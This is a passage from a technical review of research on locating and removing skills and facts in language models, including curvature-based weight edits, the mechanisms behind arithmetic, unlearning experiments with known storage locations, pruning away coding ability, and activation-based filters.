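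In this model, a head separates two tasks because they make conflicting demands on it. The same mechanism could explain why Nguyen and colleagues found, in each of the twelve combinations of language model and task they tried, heads whose removal improved performance. But the theory uses heavily simplified weights and takes the features as given, and they do not claim that it identifies the cause in real language models.

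## The case that shared versus narrow machinery matters more than skill versus fact

The third position sorts abilities by how widely a model uses the machinery behind them. The composition argument and the argument from many inputs instead sort them into skills and facts. Some machinery helps with almost any text and some with only a narrow range of inputs, and a skill or a fact can depend on either kind. The main evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues, who removed narrowly used directions from a model's weights and measured which abilities got worse.

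### Loss curvature

They found these directions by measuring the curvature of the loss. At the end of training, the loss has almost no slope, so the cost of a small change to the weights depends on how sharply the loss bends upward. For a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in a direction with curvature $c$, the loss rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\varepsilon^2$$

A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 when the curvature is 100, but by 0.005 when it is 1. Deleting a direction is a much larger step, so curvature is only a guide to what deletion will do.

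A direction can be sharply curved for one text and almost flat on average. Suppose a researcher measures curvature on 1,000 texts. A direction that helps with grammar has a curvature of 2 on every text, so its average is 2. Another direction, which the model uses only to recite one memorized text, has a curvature of 100 on that text and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.1. Earlier researchers linked memorization to high curvature because they looked at one example at a time, but the grammar direction has the higher curvature when averaged over all the texts.

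Merullo and colleagues write that the idiosyncratic directions largely cancel out, but "dilution" is more accurate because this measure of curvature is never negative. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that shared directions line up across examples and add together, while a direction that matters for a single example shrinks in proportion to the size of the dataset.

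Calculating curvature exactly is impractical for a large model. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, and a table with an entry for every pair of weights would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues therefore used an approximation known as K-FAC:

$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}]$$

$F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's predictions change when its weights change, and is used here in place of average curvature. The vector $a$ contains the activations entering the matrix, $g$ contains the gradients on its output side, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. $A$ records which inputs tend to be active together, and $G$ records which outputs tend to affect the loss together. The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of $G$ multiplies the whole of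 $A$. In the example, the two small tables together have 116 million entries. The approximation assumes that activations and gradients vary independently.

### Removing the flat directions

The approximation also makes directions easy to rank. $G$ splits into output patterns $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$, and $A$ splits into input patterns $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$. Each pair of patterns is one direction in the weight matrix $W$, and its curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit has three steps:

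1. Calculate how much of each pair the matrix contains, $C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$.
2. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total.
3. Set $C_{ij}$ to zero for all other pairs and rebuild the matrix.

If the output strengths are 5 and 1 and the input strengths are 4 and 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1, for a total of 30. The first pair alone accounts for more than 60 percent of that total, so an edit can delete the other three directions and still keep most of the curvature.

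Merullo and colleagues averaged over about 20 million tokens and kept 60 percent of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B. The model's training data are public, so they could collect passages it had memorized. When given 64 tokens from one of these passages, the model reproduced the next 48 exactly for 99.9 percent of passages before the edit and 3.4 percent afterward. For well-known historical quotations, the rate fell to 16.1 percent.

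The edit doesn't need a forget set, although the researchers used memorized passages to choose the layers. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

### Which abilities survived

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
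| Closed-book questions, answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Sorting these tasks into skills and facts would not have predicted the result. Logic and mathematics are both skills, but mathematics lost far more, and fact recall fell between them. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the model kept 83 percent of its accuracy when it had to answer from memory and 95 percent when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The subject matter was roughly the same in both cases, so most of the damage was to retrieving answers from the weights, and the model could still read and answer questions.

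A similar split appears within a single school-level problem, in which Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 80 and 160 sheep, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues note that not all of the edited model's answers were this close to the original's. But the same pattern appears in other scores. Accuracy fell from 29.2 to 11.6 percent on multistep arithmetic and from 62.4 to 39.6 percent on counting objects, while it stayed at about 82 percent on a puzzle about who is lying.

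Facts also differed from one another. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by a few points at most, but accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78 percent. The ranking of relations by frequency is rough because the researchers took it from an earlier model trained on different data. Even so, some facts were more fragile than arithmetic and others were about as robust as logic, so facts varied more among themselves than they differed, on average, from mathematics.

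General damage to the model doesn't explain this pattern. Merullo and colleagues also applied BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that searches for individual weights to switch off. It made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than the curvature edit did, but the model kept 90 percent of its accuracy on GSM8K word problems and 97 percent on PopQA's factual questions, compared with 66 and 74 percent after the curvature edit.

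The high retention figures for logic are less certain. On a multiple-choice test, even a model that has lost the skill keeps the score it would get by guessing. On a two-choice test of logical fallacies, accuracy fell from 54 to 52 percent, so the model kept 96 percent of its score but lost half its margin over chance. Gains can also mislead. The researchers show a Boolean question that the original model got wrong and the edited model got right through two errors that happened to lead to the correct answer. It replaced an "or" with an "and" and wrongly evaluated "False or not True" as true. Still, accuracy on the puzzle about lying was well above chance before and after the edit, so at least some reasoning survived.

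### Narrow compared with what

Average curvature depends on which texts a researcher averages over. If sums are rare in the 20 million tokens, directions for arithmetic will look flat even if the model relies on them heavily whenever it does a sum. Arithmetic could then look narrow partly because of the sample.

The choice of data used to calculate curvature can affect the result. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small image classifier on pictures with 10 percent false labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. When they calculated curvature from correctly labelled pictures, the most curved directions in one late layer favoured real classification over the memorized labels. This separation was weaker when they included the falsely labelled pictures.

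The effect also depends on the layer. In another version of the experiment, the classifier had to memorize 500 images of random noise. Keeping about 45 directions in the first layer was enough for nearly full accuracy on real pictures, but accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30 percent. Bernstein and colleagues found no such separation in the last layer. Merullo and colleagues edited only three late layers of the language model, so abilities might suffer in a different order if other layers were edited.

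### How models add numbers

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic was fragile either because the model had memorized sums or because exact calculation requires narrowly used directions. Research on addition gives two accounts of what such directions might do.

The first, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), reports that a model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Given prompts such as "226 − 68 =", Llama3-8B used a few attention heads to copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of this computation. Most of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made answers in that range more likely.

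Several neurons of this kind can together solve a sum that none of them could solve alone. Suppose one favours answers between 150 and 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178, and only 158 also fits the third.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into types like these, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the type's pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and by less on other sums. This would explain how a skill can depend on narrow machinery, since each rule helps with only some sums. It also makes the skill look more like a collection of stored items than a single procedure.

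The second account is more orderly. In Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, the proposal is that models represent a number $a$ as a helix:

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The matrix $C$ converts the nine numbers in the brackets into the model's activations. Each period $T$ works like a clock face with $T$ positions. On the clock with ten positions, 27 points to 7 and 35 points to 5. Turning by 7 and then by 5 goes once around and ends at 2, the last digit of 62. On the clock with 100 positions, turning by 27 and then by 35 ends at 62.

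To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the helix approximation into GPT-J in place of the real activation for a number. On addition, this restored 86 percent of the effect of patching the real activation, compared with 74 percent for a general-purpose summary of the same size. Deleting the helix directions harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. But the general-purpose summary did better than the helix on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

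The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that takes input from the ten-position clock would respond to last digits, and one that takes input from the straight part of the helix would respond to a range of values. Nikankin and colleagues consider such periodic features only part of the mechanism. The difference still matters for removing the skill. If addition depends on a few directions that represent numbers, deleting them should disable addition in general, though the model may also need them for dates and prices. If it depends on thousands of separate rules, deleting some would leave many sums intact.

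Narrow machinery can still be used across many kinds of prompt. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) posed the same calculations in symbols, Python code and word problems. They found a set of neurons common to all three formats, mostly in the later half of the network, that was necessary and largely sufficient for the answer as long as all attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact. Because the formats look so different, this is good evidence that the neurons are used consistently across prompts.

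They also took calculations that the model had solved in one format but failed in another, and copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction. However, the successful run already contained the answer, so these neurons may only have transmitted it.

### Skills and facts in different languages

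If skills relied on shared machinery and facts on narrow machinery, a model trained in two languages should share its skills between them but learn many facts separately. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found strong evidence for the second half of this prediction. They inserted 2,048 facts about invented entities into the training data, varying how often each appeared in each language. They then estimated how much one exposure in language $B$ helped the model answer in language $A$, compared with one exposure in $A$ itself:

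$$\mathrm{CL}_{\mathrm{eq}} = 100 \times \frac{\text{gain in } A \text{ per exposure in } B}{\text{gain in } A \text{ per exposure in } A}$$

A score of 100 percent would mean that exposures in either language were equally useful. The average score for English and Arabic across both directions was 0.9 percent in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9 percent in one with seven billion. In the smaller model, if a set of English exposures raised accuracy in English by 20 points, the same number of Arabic exposures would raise it by about 0.2 points. Yet the bilingual model predicted English text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone, so it had learned something general from the Arabic text.

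The cause may have little to do with facts as such. When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that had identical structure but used different tokens, facts still did not transfer. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, used the same method to study language learning in general. With eight copies of English, a 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps to reach the same loss. The model failed to share grammar and other regularities across the copies, as well as individual facts. Starting the copies with identical word vectors removed the slowdown, so a shared solution was possible, but ordinary training had not produced it. Real languages share more cues than these copies, and Howe and Wingate found partial sharing in models trained on real languages.

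A model's skill can also depend on the language it is using. *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) had three models with three to four billion parameters play games against themselves, with each side using a different language. On average, every model played best in English, and Hebrew was among its weakest languages. In the game of Nim, which has a known winning strategy, two of the models both mentioned the strategy and won less often in Arabic and Hebrew.

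Some of these skills were present but hard to access. Gemma played noughts and crosses poorly in German, but reasoning in English about the German game closed 89 percent of the gap with its English performance. The gain in poker was smaller and less consistent. Cheng and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results don't show whether the model stored a skill once or several times. Circuit studies give more direct evidence of sharing. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which one circuit handled both digits and Spanish number words.

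Researchers also disagree about whether facts are stored separately. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) relies on studies suggesting that models store most knowledge independently of language, with exceptions especially among less common facts. The invented facts that Gaber and colleagues used may behave more like rare facts than famous ones. If so, dividing what a model stores by how widely the model uses it fits their results better than dividing it into skills and facts.

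### Whether coding is a collection of facts

Some people who work on unlearning go further and argue that skills such as coding consist largely of fact-like items. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing a recursive function, which calls itself, requires knowing a particular pattern. A developer could remove these items as if they were facts, and much of the skill would disappear with them. The argument holds only if the model can't recover the missing items. A model that reasons at length might work them out, and a user could put the syntax in the prompt.

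Others reply that arbitrary facts and learned skills use different kinds of circuits. No rule connects a person's name to their date of birth, so the network has to store the link, and researchers have had little success interpreting the neurons that store many such links. A skill has regularities that researchers can sometimes trace and edit directly. If this is right, skills should be easier to remove than large collections of facts.

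Arithmetic partly supports both arguments. It seems to depend on many small rules, as the first argument suggests, but researchers can read those rules, as the second suggests. The sheep problem indicates that one task can combine fragile calculations with more robust steps for setting up the problem. It is unclear whether coding works the same way. The curvature edit barely changed accuracy on computer science exam questions, from 26.1 to 26.3 percent, but these questions do not require the model to write programs.

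### Narrow does not mean exclusive

The curvature edit harmed arithmetic and facts together, which limits what we can learn from it about removing either one alone. A direction has low average curvature when it matters for few texts, but those texts can involve more than one ability. For example, a direction that is useful for only one text in 10,000 could still help with both adding numbers and recalling birthdays.

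The edit may have damaged both arithmetic and fact recall because they use some of the same narrow directions, or because it deleted different directions that each uses. Merullo and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. The arithmetic heads that Bair and colleagues found make some separation plausible. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also reports largely separate circuits for arithmetic and language tasks in five models, though it used only one method to find the circuits and the language tasks varied widely.

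Bernstein and colleagues showed that separation can be incomplete. In the classifier that had memorized noise images, they deleted the nine directions to which its output for a single image was most sensitive. When that image was a real picture, accuracy on new real pictures fell only from 84.3 to 83.1 percent. When it was a noise image, accuracy on all the noise images fell from 100 to 75.6 percent, so the directions behind one memorized image also mattered for others.

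A researcher could test a language model in the same way by ranking the flat directions by how strongly sums activate them, deleting only the highest-ranked ones, and then asking the model factual questions. If factual recall survived, arithmetic and facts would share only a broad category. If factual recall fell as much as arithmetic, they would share narrow machinery, and curvature alone could not separate them.

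### Predictions that would separate the three positions

All three positions are consistent with the finding that arithmetic is fragile. But they make different predictions about pairs of abilities that researchers have chosen based on how widely the model uses the machinery behind each ability.

| Comparison | Shared primitives | Many inputs | Narrow or shared machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skill with narrow machinery and a skill with shared machinery | Removing either harms other skills | Both are easy to locate with enough examples | The narrow skill is easier to remove cleanly |
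| An obscure fact and a famous fact | Both are easy to remove cleanly | Both are hard to locate consistently | The famous fact is less vulnerable to deletion of narrow directions |
| A skill and a fact with equally narrow machinery | Removing the skill does more harm elsewhere | The skill is easier to locate consistently | The two behave about equally |

The last comparison is the most useful because it holds constant whether the machinery is shared or narrow, the property that matters most under the third position. If a large difference between skills and facts remained, the distinction between them would still matter. In the second comparison, the different results for common and rare relations already favour the third position, but they come from one model and a rough measure of frequency.

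Researchers would have to measure how narrow the machinery is before removing anything, and a task's rarity is a poor substitute for that measurement. A puzzle with newly invented rules may be absent from the training data but still require only common reasoning steps. Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly each task activated flat and curved directions, and the results broadly matched how much the edit reduced performance on each task. Memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions about 1.6 times as strongly as open-book science questions did.

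Repeating the edit with curvature averaged over texts full of sums would test whether curvature reflects the model's machinery or the choice of texts. If arithmetic then survived, its fragility in OLMo-2 7B would have come largely from how rarely sums appeared in the original texts.

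## Whether a known location makes removal cleaner

All three positions assume that knowing where an ability is helps a developer remove it. Hase and colleagues tested a similar assumption about editing and found that tracing hardly predicted where edits would work. Removal is a harder test because the model has to keep its other abilities, and the removed ability has to stay gone when someone rephrases the question or trains the model further. A known location might help with only one of these requirements.

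The strongest tests involve facts, because researchers can write invented facts into weights they choose and so know where the facts are stored. In the experiments on skills, researchers had to infer the location from activations.

### Unlearning facts in a known location

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first compared three published methods for choosing which weights to update. They tried to make two models forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Each method ranked the models' value vectors. A value vector is the set of weights through which one MLP neuron adds to the residual stream. The researchers then ran the same unlearning procedure on the top 10 percent from each ranking and, for comparison, on a random 10 percent.

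An aggressive method forgets more than a cautious one but also damages more of what the model should keep, so a single pair of scores can be misleading. Lee and colleagues therefore measured the whole trade-off. They scored models by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer before it can produce the rest, the score is 0.75. They mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, plotted forgetting against retention for each mixture, and calculated the area under the curve. A larger area, up to a maximum of 1, means a better trade-off.

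| Value vectors updated | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Most active on the forget set (Activations) | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Chosen by gradients (WAGLE) | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Chosen by gradients (MemFlex) | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Random selection did best in both models, even though WAGLE and MemFlex are designed to find weights that matter for the forget set and not for the retain set. When the researchers updated only 5 percent of the vectors or used a different unlearning objective, WAGLE's area was 0.005 larger than random selection's. It still did worse on a second measure, how much the model has forgotten by the time its general performance has dropped by 5 percent.

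The three methods may simply have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues created a true location:

1. They trained a model on the facts it should keep, updating all its weights.
2. They picked a random 10 percent of the value vectors and taught the model the remaining facts by changing only those vectors.
3. They made the model unlearn these facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10 percent.

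Knowing the true location made almost no difference. With one common unlearning objective, the area in Llama was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for a random one. Across four objectives and two models, the average gap in area was at most 0.018, and no difference was close to statistically significant. Five repetitions per condition could miss a small advantage, but a large one would have shown up.

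This is possible because a model can cancel a stored fact without erasing it. Suppose that learning a fact raises one number in a value vector by 1, and that the vector's neuron has an activation of 2 when the model reads the question. The layer's output then rises by 2. Lowering the same number by 0.5 in another vector, whose neuron has an activation of 4, cancels the rise. The model no longer gives the answer, but the stored change remains and will affect the output again on any prompt that activates only the first neuron.

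Lee and colleagues found evidence that such compensation is easy. They trained each region to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the model that was never trained on the forget set. The random region matched those outputs about as closely as the true one did.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports a similar result for knowledge that models acquired in ordinary training. It identifies parameter vectors that encode concrete concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely altered these vectors and mostly suppressed them during inference. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

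The experiment with a true location measured forgetting and retention, but it did not test whether the facts returned after further training, which is where cancelling and erasing should differ most. The model had also learned the facts to keep with all its weights before it stored the facts to forget in some of them. Updating the true location therefore put retained facts at risk, just as updating a random location did.

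### Whether unlearned facts return

Boglioni and colleagues addressed both limits in LACUNA. They divided 1,200 profiles of invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the weights. Training on a profile changed only its group's weights. Three groups supplied the facts to forget, and the other three the facts to keep. Ordinary text still updated every weight, so each region excluded the other groups' profiles but not the model's general abilities. Regions of 1 or 2 percent were too small for either the 1B or the 7B model to memorize the profiles reliably.

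The researchers then tested three published unlearning methods and a fourth that was given the location of the weights that held the facts. To measure how precisely each method targeted those weights, they scored every weight by the size and direction of its change during unlearning. Localization precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget region scores higher than a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. There are several ways to calculate the scores, and the researchers used the most favourable result for each method.

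| Method | Localization precision (1B) | Tokens of forgotten email addresses still correct (1B) | Change on MMLU, a general exam, across four kinds of detail (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | +0.1 to +0.4 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | −1.5 to +0.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | −30.8 to −25.1 |
| Told the location | 0.915 | 1.6% | −1.5 to +0.7 |

A model can stop giving an answer without much change to the weights that store it. SimNPO removed most of the email addresses, although it targeted the weights storing them hardly better than chance. On phone numbers in the 1B model, MemFlex left 1.5 percent of the tokens correct, compared with 6.3 percent for the method given the location. But MemFlex also lowered the model's confidence in the facts it should have kept. The model still chose the right token for those facts 98.8 percent of the time, yet the average probability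 it gave to a complete correct answer was 0.8 percent, compared with 99.8 percent for the method given the location.

SimNPO's damage to general knowledge is harder to interpret. It lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points but the 1B model's by at most 3, so some of the damage may come from the training settings rather than poor targeting.

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the facts would return by training the unlearned models on details of other invented people and then questioning them about 100 forgotten profiles. They counted a profile as leaked if the model revealed the forgotten detail at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, the informed method leaked the fewest profiles at both model sizes, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many.

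There were exceptions. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the informed method did for phone numbers and driver's licences. The 7B model leaked no phone numbers after treatment with MemFlex, usually one of the weakest methods. Models treated with SimNPO and the informed method also tended to leak the same people's details, which suggests that some facts are hard to remove whatever the method, though the overlap is based on few leaked profiles.

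A more serious problem is that, besides using the known location, the informed method had a different unlearning objective from SimNPO. That objective raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The method could also change only 15 percent of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues did not apply the same objective to a random 15 percent, the kind of control that Lee and colleagues used, so some of the advantage could come from the objective or from limiting the update to any small set of weights.

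The two experiments are compatible if a known location barely improves the immediate trade-off but helps keep removed facts from returning. The results could also differ because only Boglioni and colleagues kept the facts to forget and the facts to keep in separate weights. Running the missing control with and without separate weights would show which explanation is right.

### Editing where the model looks a fact up

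In ordinary models, nobody chooses in advance where knowledge is stored, and methods that search for the location can find different stages of the same computation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages in recalling a fact. First, MLP layers look up what the model knows about a subject and add it to the residual stream. Then later components extract the requested attribute and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and similar methods look for components with a large effect on the output. Guo and colleagues suspected that these methods favour the extraction components, which many facts share. Changing those components could block one way of retrieving the fact but leave other ways open.

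They tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, partly with facts about which of three sports an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read the athlete's sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. This doesn't work for the facts in CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few categories, so there they used path patching to find the components that write the answer, and then the MLPs that supply those components with information. They replaced sets of 16 or 64 facts with false ones by fine-tuning only the chosen parts, and gave every localization method the same number of parameters to change.

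Three tests checked whether the original facts had survived editing. The first used a multiple-choice question instead of the sentence used for editing. The second retrained the model on the true answers to half of the edited facts and checked whether it also recovered the other half, which would suggest that it had kept them. The third used probes to look for the original answers in the activations.

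Edits to the lookup layers held up better on all three tests and caused fewer side effects. Edits at places chosen by their effect on the output often did the same as or worse than fine-tuning the whole model. But the advantage depended on the task. When the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf, most of the methods performed about equally. A change that applies to all basketball players may be easy to make at either stage, because the model can learn to replace one answer with another without changing what it stores about each player.

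This is better evidence that knowing a location helps than the comparison of attribution methods on TOFU, but it concerns a different kind of location. The lookup layers serve many facts, so finding them doesn't show where any single fact is stored. It seems to help to intervene before the fact enters the residual stream and becomes available to every later component. A skill may have no such point if the composition argument is right and the model assembles the skill from operations spread over many layers.

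### Pruning away the ability to code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove a whole skill, writing code, by switching off MLP neurons. Their method, selective pruning, gives each neuron $n$ a score:

$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}, \qquad I(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|$$

Here $z_n(d)$ is the neuron's activation on input $d$, $I$ is the average size of that activation over a dataset, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6, while one that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1. The method removes the first and keeps the second, even though the second is more active on code.

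The score therefore estimates exclusivity with little compute. It measures activity rather than the effect of ablation, so it can also select neurons that are active on code but contribute little to the model's performance on it. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2 percent of the neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a removed component.

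In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, reducing accuracy on code by about 35 percent also reduced accuracy on general text by 5 percent. An 80 percent reduction on code came with a 20 percent reduction on general text. These figures measure accuracy at predicting the next token, so a 35 percent loss would probably ruin most programs, but a 5 percent loss on all other text is also considerable.

Separating Python from other programming languages was harder than separating code from general text. This is consistent with the idea that removal is less clean when skills share neurons, since programming languages share features such as loops, brackets and variable names. How removable a skill seems therefore depends on what the developer wants to keep. Neurons that look specialized when the retain set is general text can look shared when it is other code.

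Separability varied between models too. During pruning, the gap between the accuracy lost on code and on general text peaked at 59.6 points in OPT-1.3B and 46.2 in Pythia-1.4B. Only OPT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that this makes neurons more specialized. The models also differ in other ways, but the explanation fits Michaud and colleagues' finding that training affects how entangled two skills are.

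Pochinkov and Schoots found that pruning whole attention heads separated coding from other abilities less well than pruning MLP neurons did. This is surprising given how much Bair and colleagues damaged mathematical ability with five heads. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether further training would restore the ability to code.

### Shifting activations and blocking answers

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, also found that selective pruning works better for some pairs of skills than for others. It could remove mathematics from their models while keeping Python, but when they tried the reverse, the models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01 percent of their neurons.

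Li and colleagues attribute this to neurons that coding and maths share. In Gemma-2B, for example, they found neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords and also to numbers. Sharing alone doesn't explain why removal worked in only one direction, because the shared neurons are the same whichever skill is removed. Part of the reason may be that the retain set contained only maths problems. A neuron that the model needs for producing text in general could have looked exclusive to code if it was less active on those problems.

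Li and colleagues proposed two alternatives that leave the weights alone. The first, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's value while the model is running. It records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the neuron's input on the skill to forget ($f$) and the skill to retain ($r$). When a new value $v$ looks more typical of the skill to forget, the method usually replaces it with

$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

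Suppose a neuron has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 on maths problems, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on code. A value of 5 is one standard deviation above the maths mean. The formula changes it to 0.5, which is one standard deviation below the code mean. The new value is typical of the neuron during coding, and reversing the sign of the deviation scrambles the information the neuron carried.

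Neuron Adjust can disturb other abilities because it treats each neuron separately. In a reading comprehension test in seven languages, it removed English, Spanish and Hindi fairly cleanly, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused large losses in at least one other language.

The second method, Key Space Detection, uses the activations of all the neurons in a layer together. Li and colleagues recorded these activations on many prompts that require the skill, then defined a box around their average that extends a fixed number of standard deviations in each dimension. If the activations on a new prompt fall inside the box, the system stops and returns the message "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box extending between 15 and 20 standard deviations contained the activations for nearly all the maths prompts and none of the coding prompts.

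For most skills, this method lowered performance on the target by more than 80 percent and on other abilities by less than 10 percent. The results for Llama-3-70B, with boxes for mathematics and Python at once, were even more selective:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 47.5% | 8.1% |
| MBPP (Python) | 61.1% | 0.5% |
| MMLU (general exam) | 64.9% | 64.8% |

These numbers look better than those for any method that removes a skill from the weights, but they don't measure removal. The model can still do mathematics, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the filter. The filter only has to consistently recognize that a prompt calls for the skill, so the result doesn't show whether the skill has components of its own.

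The consistency may also be partly due to the dataset. MMLU includes mathematics questions, and the score would probably have fallen by more than 0.1 points if the filter had blocked them. The filter may therefore recognize word problems in the style of GSM8K rather than mathematics in general. Li and colleagues also tested Python on MBPP+, but that benchmark checks the programs more thoroughly and doesn't reword the requests. A user might get past the filter by rewording a request. The circuits that Wu and colleagues found similarly changed when the prompt template did.

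### Models that differ in how separate biology is

The experiments on skills use different tasks, datasets and methods, so it is hard to tell how much exclusivity contributes. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt compared six models of 254 million parameters each, all trained on the same Wikipedia text, with biology as the subject to forget. They separated biology from everything else with selective gradient masking, a training technique that steers what the model learns from chosen texts into a small set of weights. They applied it for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training.

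To check that this had worked, they measured how far apart biology articles and other articles were in the final layer's activations. The separation grew with the amount of masking, mostly as masking rose from 40 to 60 percent. They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods without using any information about where the biology knowledge was.

When the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, the most separated models had a fourfold advantage with two methods, one that directly raises the error on biology text and one that pushes the activations for that text in random directions. The advantage was only 1.3-fold with a third method, which moves the weights as far as possible from their original values while training on other text.

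Some of these differences are less certain than they appear from the ratios. For the method with the 1.3-fold advantage, the models' error ranges overlapped. Pushing activations in random directions did so little damage to other knowledge that even a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the model with 20 percent masking did about as well as the most separated ones.

Knowledge close to biology is a harder test because the unlearning methods were not set up to protect it. In medicine, chemistry and earth science, the least separated model again suffered about four times as much damage from the method that raises the error on biology. The method that moves the weights produced the same ordering, but the error ranges overlapped. The third method showed no clear ordering.

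Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Masking alters how a model trains, so it may also have changed other properties that affect unlearning, such as how concentrated the knowledge is. The technique directs biology into one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer, so in models where biology knowledge was more separate, it was probably also more concentrated. The experiment therefore can't fully distinguish the effects of exclusivity from those of concentration.

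### Which property best predicts clean removal

The best predictor of whether other abilities will survive a removal is whether the deleted weights matter only for the target. Mathematics is the clearest case for a skill. Christ and colleagues could delete it without wrecking other abilities only when they first spared the weights that also mattered for other text. The skill and the method of scoring weights were the same with and without this step, and the main difference was whether the deleted weights mattered only for mathematics.

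Concentration does not predict clean removal nearly as well. Lee and colleagues confined facts to a tenth of the value vectors, and knowing which tenth brought no measurable benefit. Bair and colleagues found an extreme case in universal heads, where an ability can depend heavily on a single head that almost every other ability also needs. When an ability is concentrated, a developer has fewer components to change, but just as many other abilities can depend on those components.

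Consistency is most useful for recognizing and blocking a skill, but it also matters for removal. If a skill's components change with the wording, a developer who removes one set leaves others that still work. But even consistent components can be widely shared with other skills. Huang and colleagues found nearly identical neurons on two halves of GSM8K, and erasing them also damaged emotion classification.

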